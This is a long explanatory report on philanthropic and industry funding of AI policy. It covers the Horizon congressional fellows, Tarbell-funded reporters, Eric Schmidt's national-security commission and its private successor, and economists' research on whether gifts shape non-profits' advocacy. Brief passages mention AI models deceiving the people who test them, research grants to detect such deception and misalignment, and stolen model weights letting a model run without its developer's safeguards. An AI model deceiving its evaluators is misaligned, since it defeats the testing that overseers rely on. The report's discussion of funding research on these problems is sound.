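| Senator Martin Heinrich | AI | The senator decides policy; the fellow always works under senior aides |
| Senator Mike Rounds | AI | No reply |
| Senator Todd Young | Biosecurity | The fellow has limited involvement in AI policy |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | AI; came straight from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on the licensing plan |
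| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired them |

Politico wrote that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. Its evidence was an Open Philanthropy web page saying that fellows would help draft legislation and educate members, and photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum with technology executives. Politico did not identify any clause that a fellow had written, or any instruction from Horizon or Open Philanthropy. The most specific lobbying in the article was by a RAND researcher, not a Horizon fellow. He said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers.

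The article has better evidence about recruitment. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Three years later, an effective altruism jobs board still filed its listing for the programme, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, under "Global catastrophic risks". Horizon could treat every applicant fairly and still end up with many who share its funder's concerns, because those are the people most likely to see the advertisement.

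Some retellings went further than Politico had. Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". But Horizon published its fellows' names and biographies on its website, where Politico found some of them.

### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Applied consistently, this rule would stop the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which campaigns on health, from paying for health policy fellows, and would force most other programmes to close. Stretton's narrower point, that fellows should not draft laws their backers might profit from, is easier to defend, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. But he was wrong to describe the fellows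 as the AI industry's staffers, because a charity paid them.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure" of where fellows come from. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation through which a pro-Israel lobby might pay for foreign policy staff. His remedy is much easier to carry out than Stretton's, since an office would only have to publish the fellow's name, the programme and its main donors. But Horizon would have to cooperate. When Politico asked what share of its money came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer.

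Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were its consultants. The 2022 document suggests the two organizations were less separate than he described. Levine also said Open Philanthropy funded many AI policy groups that did not share its concerns about catastrophe.

### Export controls

About two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* came closer to describing what fellows did, using profiles that Horizon had published. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked on "supporting export controls". Another, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers those controls, had researched whether they could reduce risks from AI and biology combined. Both received offers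 to stay in government. Many effective altruists favour limits on selling advanced chips to China, so the fellows had worked on a policy that Horizon's funders cared about.

The Examiner also noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The bill is weak evidence of the fellow's influence. Many people who worry mainly about China's military also want chip controls, and a senator who already wanted them might have asked for a fellow who knew the subject.

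Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that hosts direct all the fellows' work. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI and against burdensome regulation. The fellows' views evidently differ, though a few dissenting essays don't show what the rest think.

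### How to test for influence

A placement proves that a fellow had access to an office. To prove influence, a reporter would need evidence such as dated drafts of a bill showing the fellow's changes, and some sign that the senator would not have made them anyway. Such records are hard to get because Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The act does cover federal agencies, so a reporter could request the emails of the fellow who worked on export controls at the Commerce Department, although the department could withhold internal advice.

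Researchers could also compare offices before and after a fellow arrived. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that offices with a fellow went from one AI bill a year to three, while similar offices without one went from one to two and a half. Interest in AI was rising everywhere, so the best estimate of the fellow's effect would be the difference between the two increases, or half a bill a year.

Similar offices without a fellow are hard to find, since those that already want to legislate on AI are the most likely to want one. Horizon's matching process offers a way round this, because most fellows turn down at least one offer, and the offices they turn down wanted a fellow too. Horizon presumably knows which offices these were. Comparing them with the offices that fellows chose would be a much fairer test, though 15 congressional placements are too few to detect a small effect. Researchers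 would also have to read the bills, because a fellow might help an office write more bills without bringing their content closer to the funder's views.

### The new think tanks of 2023

Think tanks publish their proposals, so outsiders can at least compare them with their funders' views. A week after Politico's investigation, Matsakis wrote in Semafor about three new groups and linked most of the new think tanks to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy was indirectly funding the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but the other two groups reported other backers. Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company, said he was the only funder of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Daniel Colson, a serial entrepreneur, had started the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

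Gastfriend had helped start an effective altruism group at Harvard, and Colson had once co-directed a project to create such groups at every college, though by 2023 he was trying to distance himself from the movement. The founders' shared background suggests that people with similar beliefs founded similar groups, and that Open Philanthropy did not have to create each one. Colson was already warning about superintelligence two years before Tallinn's fund recommended its 2025 grant to his institute. The fund therefore seems to have chosen a group that already held these views, although nobody outside the institute can say what its first, anonymous donors wanted.

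Matsakis also reported, citing an unnamed source, that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. Neither organisation replied, and she did not say what they were coordinating on, which could have ranged from joint lobbying to avoiding duplicate papers.

### Reporters on the Tarbell Center's payroll

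The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs a similar programme for newsrooms. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, applicants take a work test, then interview with Tarbell and later with newsrooms. Fellows spend three months studying AI and journalism and nine months as reporters, with a possible extra year. They earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows earn up to $135,000. CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review have hosted fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also lists Bloomberg, NBC News and the Guardian as hosts, and reports that the programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

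Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a grant database, records $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022, of which 89% came from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Tallinn. Open Philanthropy made one grant of $575,000 for the fellowship as part of its work to build the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. That is a strange category for independent journalism. Critics can fairly conclude from it that the funder hoped for more than good reporting, though it doesn't show that the fellows did what the funder hoped.

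Tarbell says it keeps a firewall between its donors and its own work, and another between itself and the newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

The second firewall depends on newsrooms doing as Tarbell asks, and NBC News at first did not. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow there reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, which had given Tarbell $150,000. NBC added a disclosure only after OpenAI complained privately, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). OpenAI objected to the funding of the reporting, not its content. NBC should have disclosed the gift from the start, but it was less than 1% of Tarbell's income and the story was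 still accurate.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that the organization never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles", and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit reporting that it could not answer. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of TIME, said the funder was not involved in coverage decisions. Semafor also took on a fellow in 2025, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

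### Did the coverage change?

The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' stories and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. But its examples include eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bias and data centers' electricity use, mostly present harms that critics accuse safety-aligned donors of neglecting. The review also had no comparison group. The Examiner noted that negative headlines attract more readers, so reporters without Tarbell's support may have written just as many negative stories. A better test would compare fellows with colleagues who covered AI for the same outlet, or an outlet's stories before and after its fellow arrived.

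Tarbell also gives reporters grants, separate from its fellowships, that average more than $7,600 a story. The Dossier treats these grants as payment for fearful coverage. The average is about five weeks' pay at the lowest fellowship salary, a plausible cost for an investigation. The article also complains that readers scroll past the line disclosing the grant, which confirms that newsrooms often print the disclosure.

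Some evidence favours Tarbell. Tani found that fellows had written critically about Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which embarrassed the safety side by exposing Public First Action's hidden election spending. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, wrote that fellows who interviewed him made fewer errors than most journalists and asked critical questions. But he wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, so he was both a source for its reporters and a supporter.

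Even if a firewall protects individual stories, Tarbell still chooses which journalism to pay for, and that choice is becoming more important. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell would give newsrooms $10 million by the end of 2027, after making about $400,000 in grants over four years. The first of the new grants went to National Public Radio (NPR), which received $480,000 for a video podcast, *Machine Gods*, and $250,000 for a desk that covers power and influence. A newsroom that relies on such a grant to pay a whole team has more to lose by annoying Tarbell than one that hosts a single fellow. The priorities Abu-Fadel lists include how AI companies and their political allies influence regulation. That would cover Anthropic and Public First, but it is less clear that it would cover Coefficient Giving.

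AI companies fund journalism too. OpenAI and Microsoft paid for a $10 million programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). OpenAI has also renewed a $5 million commitment to local newsrooms, Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports. OpenAI's original gift helped newsrooms build AI products, while Tarbell pays people to report on AI, so Tarbell's money is more directly tied to coverage. But an editor whose newsroom depends on OpenAI's money may hesitate to offend the company. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), the Pulitzer Center accuses technology companies of using grants to capture the media and spread "extinction narratives", which Tarbell's critics attribute to Moskovitz. The center runs a rival fellowship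 that gives each journalist up to $25,000 to investigate AI's current effects.

Tani thought editors should be cautious about taking reporters from a group with a point of view, though he credited the fellows with scoops. When he asked a leading expert on the ethics of non-profit journalism about the arrangement, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

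## Eric Schmidt and the national-security strand

Politico reported in 2022, a year before it investigated the Horizon fellows, that Eric Schmidt's philanthropy was indirectly paying staff in the White House science office. Schmidt was Google's chief executive and then its executive chairman between 2001 and 2017. Moskovitz and Tallinn pay for AI policy work mainly because they fear a catastrophe, whereas Schmidt has mainly wanted the United States to win a technological contest with China. He also headed the government's commission on AI and national security, an official role that none of the big safety-aligned donors has had.

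### The commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee appointed Schmidt to it. Schmidt led the commission until it closed in October 2021. Its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). Another member was Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, which was one of Open Philanthropy's main policy grantees.

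Congress had asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence how to "advance the development" of AI for national security, so the commission was never likely to recommend slowing down. *The Final Report*, published in March 2021, called for the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025 and for American chips to stay at least two generations ahead of those of potential adversaries. It described $40 billion of spending as a "modest down payment" (Fortune, 2023).

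Some of their recommendations became law or policy, and others are still only recommendations:

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| A task force to plan a national AI research resource, which would give researchers computing power and data | Congress created the task force in its defence policy act for 2021 |
| Export controls on advanced chipmaking machines, matched by the Netherlands and Japan | The United States imposed broad controls in October 2022; the Dutch and Japanese governments followed in 2023 |
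| $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026 | Four leading senators endorsed the figure in a 2024 roadmap, which provided no money |
| A White House council on technology competition | The commission's former director was still asking for one in 2023 |

Counts of how much of the commission's work became law vary widely. Its former spokesperson, Tara Rigler, told The Batch that Congress had put 19 recommendations into the 2021 defence act. With Honor, an advocacy group, found seven of the commission's priorities in the act for 2022. That act also required the Pentagon to report what it was doing about the recommendations and what each activity cost, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*. The Batch says that more than 190 laws in 2021 contained the commission's ideas, but that number probably refers to bills, since Congress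 passed fewer than 100 laws that year. In a post that *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reproduces, the commission said only that it had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of them already law.

Others can claim some of the credit. The commission called for the research resource task force early in 2020, but Stanford HAI, a university institute, says it had a leading role in shaping the same legislation. The commission's influence on the chip controls is also less clear than it seems. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Chapter 14* proposed a presumption against selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines. For finished AI chips, it proposed only controls to stop buyers from using them in human rights abuses. The 2022 rules went much further and cut China off from the best AI chips.

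Congress created this commission, so its successes aren't evidence of what philanthropy can do. Schmidt's own money became important when the commission closed.

### A private successor

Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project on 5 October 2021. His family's foundation, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, paid for it. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became the project's chief executive, and Rigler its spokesperson. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that more of the commission's staff were moving over. Special Competitive Studies Project (2021) lists a board that included the commission's vice-chair, Robert Work, and Mac Thornberry, who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee when Schmidt was appointed.

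Expert commissions often try to keep working after their mandates end. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 law, also planned to continue as a non-profit, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Schmidt's project is unusual because the former chairman paid for it himself.

Late in 2023 Bajraktari spoke at one of the Senate's closed forums on AI. According to *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, he said the project was "carrying forward the mission and work" of the commission. He asked for the $32 billion and money for the research resource, reminding the senators each time that the commission had recommended it. He also thanked Senators Schumer, Rounds, Young and Heinrich for acting on the commission's strategy. Three of those four offices had hosted Horizon fellows. Nobody was hiding anything, but the senators were hearing a public commission's recommendations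 from a private group funded by the commission's former chairman.

The public has fewer rights to information about the private group than it had about the commission. The commission refused to open its meetings and records until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, where Winters was a lawyer, sued and won. The laws used in that lawsuit do not apply to a private foundation. In March 2026 the project set up what it called a National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, chaired by Bajraktari and two sitting senators, Ted Budd and Elissa Slotkin. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *SCSP Announces Launch of National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing* (2026) makes clear who created it, but someone who saw only the name could easily mistake it for a government body.

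### Investments during the commission

In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, according to Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*. One was in Beacon, which uses AI to manage freight. A week later Protocol reported that his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed companies that won federal contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren described both reports in a letter to the defence secretary (Warren, 2022). One of the companies, Rebellion Defense, could compete for up to $950 million of Air Force work. Another, Duality Technologies, won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt was still chairman.

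Schmidt's spokesperson said he had disclosed the investments. The Denver Gazette's *Former Google CEO held stakes in AI companies while consulting federal government* reported that there was no evidence of an ethics breach. Warren accepted that he had told the government about Beacon, but the public couldn't see what he had told it. Winters writes that Schmidt's financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, and that the government withheld all of it.

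Schmidt's conduct could have been legal and still been a serious conflict of interest. The criminal law that Warren cites bars officials from working on "particular matters" that affect their own finances. Ethics rules generally don't treat advice on broad national policy as a particular matter, so Schmidt could recommend billions for AI research even if his companies stood to gain. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had given him any waivers or told any member to sell shares. The Pentagon does not seem to have published an answer.

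Later disclosures were more open, though not very detailed. When Schmidt spoke on behalf of his project before a House committee on China, his *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Schmidt, 2023) listed Rebellion Defense and the AI company SandboxAQ among the businesses he directed or advised. It also mentioned "numerous investments", without giving their value.

Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry While Warning U.S* describes a $17 million investment by Schmidt's foundation in 2019 as part of a pattern of ties to Chinese AI. The watchdog treats this as hypocrisy, but such investments also make it harder to argue that he warned about China only to enrich himself, since strict controls could have hurt them.

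### Staff in the White House science office

Schmidt also gave through Schmidt Futures, a limited liability company. Politico reported in March 2022 that the company had indirectly paid the salary of Marc Aidinoff, who later became chief of staff of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Politico also found a similar arrangement for other staff at the office.

The money went through the Federation of American Scientists, a charity, because the law that lets non-profits lend staff to the government reportedly did not let a company like Schmidt Futures pay those staff directly. The federation's Day One Project placed fellows in several agencies. By December, Politico had found that Schmidt was helping to fund more than two dozen officials in the Biden administration. Grassley (2023), a letter from Senator Charles Grassley to the science office, summarises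 both reports and notes that the project had more than 20 financial backers. It is therefore unclear how much of any one salary came from Schmidt.

The best evidence about Aidinoff is an internal email from August 2021, in which an official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him and that he would join as a Day One fellow. If that is accurate, the federation was handling a payment that officials had already arranged for him. This is a closer link between donor and employee than anything Politico later found at Horizon, which chose its own fellows. Aidinoff's fellowship ended after six weeks, when he became acting chief of staff.

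The office's own lawyers saw some risk and, according to Winters, urged another employee to withdraw from a Schmidt-funded fellowship. Grassley asked the office for its agreements with the fellows and its emails about Schmidt. He is a Republican and Warren a Democrat, so members of both parties distrusted Schmidt's role. But neither senator identified a decision that an official had made to suit Schmidt, and many of the posts were in science and technology generally, with no obvious connection to AI.

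The federation is also hard to classify by donor because it has taken money from the Future of Life Institute, whose views on the pace of AI differ greatly from Schmidt's.

### What he shares with the safety-aligned donors

Both want to limit China's access to advanced chips. The commission wanted to preserve an American military advantage, while many people in AI safety also hope that controls will keep the most dangerous systems in fewer hands and give governments more time to make rules. The two groups also drew on the same research. The commission's chapter on protecting technology cites a CSET translation of a Chinese strategy and a study by Remco Zwetsloot, who later founded Horizon.

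The overlap grew in March 2025, when Schmidt published a paper on superintelligence with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued against a government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They reasoned that a country would sabotage a rival that was about to build superintelligence, and that this threat would deter both sides, an arrangement they called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) also reports objections from experts at RAND, who said that there might be no single target to disable because cloud computing spreads the work over many sites, and that a country might not know how far its rival had got. RAND and the Center for AI Safety had both received money from Open Philanthropy, but people at the two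 organisations still disagreed.

The paper also called for better protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Schmidt has raised a similar worry about models whose weights are free to download. A hostile blog post, Meaning in History's *AI Could Be Dangerous, So It's Best To Give Total Control*, quotes him asking what happens when an open-source model is "really dangerous". The blogger suspects Schmidt wants to keep AI expensive and in the hands of a few companies, much the same accusation that critics make against Moskovitz.

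The commission and safety researchers both support testing AI systems, but they mean partly different things by it. The commission devoted a chapter to establishing "justified confidence" in AI systems, which includes testing them before use. A general needs to know that a targeting system will work in battle. Safety researchers also want to know whether a model will deceive the people testing it, and would sometimes want a bad result to stop its release.

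### Speed, weapons and the China argument

Schmidt doesn't want AI development to slow down in general. Six months after the superintelligence paper, he said at a conference that he wanted America to win and its innovation to go "faster and faster" (Buntz, 2025, *‘Don’t screw it up’*). In the same talk, he worried that American companies were concentrating on human-level AI while China put AI into everyday products and robots. He can consistently oppose a race to superintelligence and want faster progress on everything else, although the same companies, chips and models are used for both.

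Schmidt has also trusted companies more than most safety advocates do. In 2023 he said the industry should set its own guardrails, because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible". He hoped the leading companies would agree not to start a "race to the bottom". His project was somewhat more open to regulation. Bajraktari told the Senate that existing regulators should handle the most consequential uses of AI for now, and that a central authority might eventually fill the gaps.

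They differ most on military use. The commission supported developing fully autonomous weapons, as long as commanders authorised their use and international law allowed it. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned against such weapons. The Batch reports that critics fear the commission's plans would start an arms race like the nuclear one. Schmidt's commercial interest is also clearer here than in research funding, because Rebellion Defense sells AI to the armed forces.

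The case for competing with China helped to justify export controls, which restrict what American companies may sell, but technology executives have also used it to oppose rules at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind. It also quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, as saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also benefited from Washington's interest in China, since its grantee CSET has built much of its reputation by studying Chinese technology.

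By 2026 Schmidt thought the chip controls were beginning to fail. In a talk that spring, which Meaning in History also quotes, he said he had strongly favoured them but that Chinese developers had found ways to build models nearly as good as America's on weaker hardware. In October he put the gap at about six months. Dünya's *Google'ın eski CEO'sundan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that he added that America was in a sense already losing, because China gives its models away. He also said Chinese companies had obtained smuggled or stolen chips. If so, the controls may have failed partly because enforcement was too weak. The narrow gap also doesn't show how far ahead China might be if it could buy chips freely.

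In the same interview, Schmidt cited Anthropic's growth as proof that AI is not a bubble. He owns about 1% of the company, according to a Bloomberg report cited in UDN's *Google前執行長：儘管技術落後美國六個月 但大陸正贏得AI大戰*. The stake was worth nearly $10 billion at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's latest private funding round. Bloomberg counts it towards his personal fortune, whereas Moskovitz has reportedly moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit. Schmidt therefore has at least as strong a financial reason as Moskovitz to favour rules that suit Anthropic, including measures against cheap Chinese rivals, but critics of the "doomer-industrial complex" rarely mention him.

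### Grants for using AI and for making it safe

Some of Schmidt's giving encourages governments to use more AI. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at two federal agencies, complains in FedScoop's *When philanthropy mandates AI solutions, taxpayers pay the price* that Schmidt and other billionaires fund public-service projects only if they involve AI. Her evidence that donors impose this condition is weaker for Schmidt than for others. In his case, she points to compulsory training for Washington's city employees, which he and Google's charitable arm support. The training recommends Google's Gemini first.

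Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit that Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy fund, also supports research into AI's dangers. Its first safety programme gave $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The total is about a fortieth of what Coefficient Giving granted for AI in 2025. Michael Belinsky, who leads the programme, called the field "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government" in a Schmidt Sciences announcement.

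In 2026 the programme offered larger grants of up to $5 million each over one to three years, according to Schmidt Sciences. *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*, posted on a forum popular with safety researchers, lists misalignment first among its aims and invites research on why models still learn goals that fail in new conditions despite their developers' precautions. A smaller pilot offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect deception in AI models. Coefficient Giving funds research on the same technical problems, and none of the three programmes requires applicants to discuss China.

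Schmidt Sciences runs a third call, on what goes wrong when many AI agents interact, jointly with a British government research agency, a charity, Google.org and Google DeepMind, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. Researchers who win these grants will study the risks of products that one of the funders builds. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, would not take DeepMind's money.

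## Does the money change what groups say and what governments do?

A researcher who takes Google DeepMind's money to study AI agents may publish what they would have published anyway, or may go easier on Google's products. Readers of the paper usually can't tell which. Grants from safety-aligned donors raise the same problem on a larger scale. Groups that depend on Coefficient Giving mostly agree with it that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This could be because the funder looks for groups that already share its worry. It could also be because groups change their views, or keep quiet about some of them, to win or keep a grant.

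It matters to the officials who take experts' advice whether funding changes what experts say or only goes to experts who already hold certain views. If it changes what they say, officials get advice that the experts don't fully believe. Otherwise, the experts are all sincere, but officials hear some views far more often than others.

### How a grant could matter

A funder can pick among existing groups or pay to create one, as Open Philanthropy did with CSET. It can attach conditions, as Anthropic did when it barred Public First Action from spending its gift on federal elections. Grantees may also censor themselves, without being asked, when they guess that something would annoy the funder. Funding also determines which questions have full-time staff. If a donor pays ten people to study how AI might help terrorists make a pathogen, and nobody to study errors in welfare software, legislators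 will get many more good proposals about pathogens. Grant databases show which groups a funder chose and sometimes the conditions it set, but not what grantees left unsaid or what nobody had the money to study.

The history of the field suggests that funders chose people who already believed AI was dangerous more than they persuaded people to believe it. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky's research institute began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up the development of very capable AI, and turned to its dangers in 2005. A few private donors gave the field modest support at first. Open Philanthropy did not begin funding AI work until 2015, so it did not need to convince these people of the danger. But Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and a large funder can make one school of thought much bigger than its rivals without changing anyone's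 mind.

### What economists found about company foundations

Nobody seems to have published a statistical study of whether Coefficient Giving's grants change what its grantees say. The best evidence of this kind concerns the charitable foundations of large American companies. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) found that a company's foundation tended to give more to charities in a congressional district when there was more overlap between the issues the company lobbied on and those the district's member handled in committee. Giving to a district fell when its member left Congress, then recovered. A charity with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to get a grant as a similar charity without one.

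To estimate how much of this giving was political, they compared it with donations from the companies' political action committees, which give to candidates. A 1% rise in the number of shared issues was associated with a 0.637% rise in those donations and a 0.040% rise in charitable giving. If all the committees' money is political, and a share *s* of the charitable money is political and responds just as strongly, then *s* × 0.637 = 0.040, so *s* is 6.3%. That share of the $18 billion that companies gave to charity in 2014 is $1.13 billion. The result depends heavily on the assumption that both kinds of political money respond equally. If the committees' donations respond twice as strongly as political charitable giving, the share doubles to 12.6%.

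That study is about why companies give, and it did not measure what they got in return. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, went further. When a federal agency drafts a rule, it must normally publish the draft, invite comments and consider them. The economists matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of foundations linked to companies in the S&P 500 and Fortune 500. They then looked at what happened after a company's foundation gave to a non-profit:

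| What they measured | Change after a recent gift |
|---|---|
| Chance that the company and the non-profit comment on the same rule in a given year | up 76%, or 46% in the strictest test |
| Similarity of their comments | up by 3% to 7% of a standard deviation |
| Similarity between the company's comment and the agency's discussion of the final rule | higher when the non-profit had also commented |

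The 76% figure comes from comparing each pair of company and non-profit with the same pair in other years, so a lasting similarity in their interests can't explain it. The strictest test also adjusts for years in which either was unusually active. In that test, gifts made the year after a comment showed no such link, which suggests that companies were not simply rewarding non-profits for commenting.

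The percentages make the effects look larger than they are. A given company and non-profit comment on the same rule in only 0.175% of years, or about one in 570. A 76% increase raises that to about one in 325. But large companies fund many non-profits, and for about 10% of the average company's comments, a non-profit it had recently supported commented on the same rule.

The evidence that gifts change what non-profits write is much weaker than the evidence that gifts lead them to speak. When Bertrand and colleagues compared the same pair over time, they estimated a shift of 6.1% of a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice when reading two letters side by side. The standard error was 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 13%.

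Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between companies' gifts and non-profits' comments on proposed rules. In the first, "comments-for-sale", non-profits change their position for money. In the second and milder one, "comments facilitation", a company notices that a group already agrees with it about a coming rule and gives the group money to take part. Bertrand and colleagues suggest there is reason to doubt the second explanation, because it requires companies to time their gifts very precisely. Facilitation would still be a problem, because an agency that doesn't know about the gift may mistake the group's comment for independent support.

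Two of their examples show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, without conditions, to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence "unclear". In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to housing and credit for poor families and minorities. The next year both told regulators that a proposed mortgage rule would shut out borrowers who couldn't afford a large down payment. The dentists seem to have changed their position, whereas the institute had good reasons of its own to object to the rule. The head of a scholarship fund that received company money told The Gazette, "No one leveraged me or anything". That may well be true, since a group that got money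 because it already agreed would feel no pressure.

Research on think tanks is less conclusive. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found a clear correlation between arms-industry funding and what think tanks recommended on the war in Ukraine, but did not try to establish that the money caused the recommendations. The Quincy Institute, which published his work, warns of self-censorship and "perspective filtering" at think tanks that depend on special interests. Both are plausible, but arms companies would also want to fund people who already favoured sending weapons, which could explain the correlation too.

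### Does this apply to Coefficient Giving?

When a company foundation and a group it funds agree on policy, the agreement can be suspicious. A bank that supports a housing charity, for example, may have no stated interest in mortgage rules. Coefficient Giving openly funds AI policy groups because it cares about AI policy, so agreement is expected. It also publishes most of its grants, so officials can look up who funds a think tank. Busy officials may not do so, however, and under the mild explanation the harm comes from officials not knowing.

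Open Philanthropy's grantees often depend on it much more than a charity depends on any one corporate donor. According to Weiss-Blatt, over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds came from Open Philanthropy. A group that can't survive without one donor has a stronger reason to please that donor than a charity that would lose only one gift of many.

The method of *Hall of Mirrors* would also be hard to use on these grantees, because it needs years both with and without a gift. CSET and the Horizon fellowship have had Open Philanthropy's money since they began, so they have no earlier record to compare. RAND is a better subject because it had advised the government for about 75 years before Open Philanthropy gave it money for AI policy in 2023, and its experts testified to Congress both before and after the first gift.

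### RAND and the Biden order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the Commerce Department about their most advanced models. The order initially defined these by the amount of computing used to train them (letter from members of the U.S. Senate, 2024), and it set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected that a cure for cancer might need a model of that size, according to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*.

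In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, blamed RAND for the rules. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section with the reporting rules. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged helping, but a spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also pointed to $16 million that Open Philanthropy had given RAND that year. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies; its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

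The dates give some evidence about whether the gifts changed RAND's advice. On 8 March 2023, before the first gift, Matheny suggested tracking where powerful computing hardware goes and what people use it for (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023). Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April. On 19 April, Matheny proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report large training runs (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He suggested a threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> "bit operations". If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, that is about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> ordinary operations, not far below the order's threshold.

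RAND had the main idea before the first gift. It had a legal method and a rough number within weeks of the gift, too soon for the money to have paid for much research. But Matheny had founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's support in 2019, so we can't tell from his March testimony what he would have said if he had never dealt with the funder.

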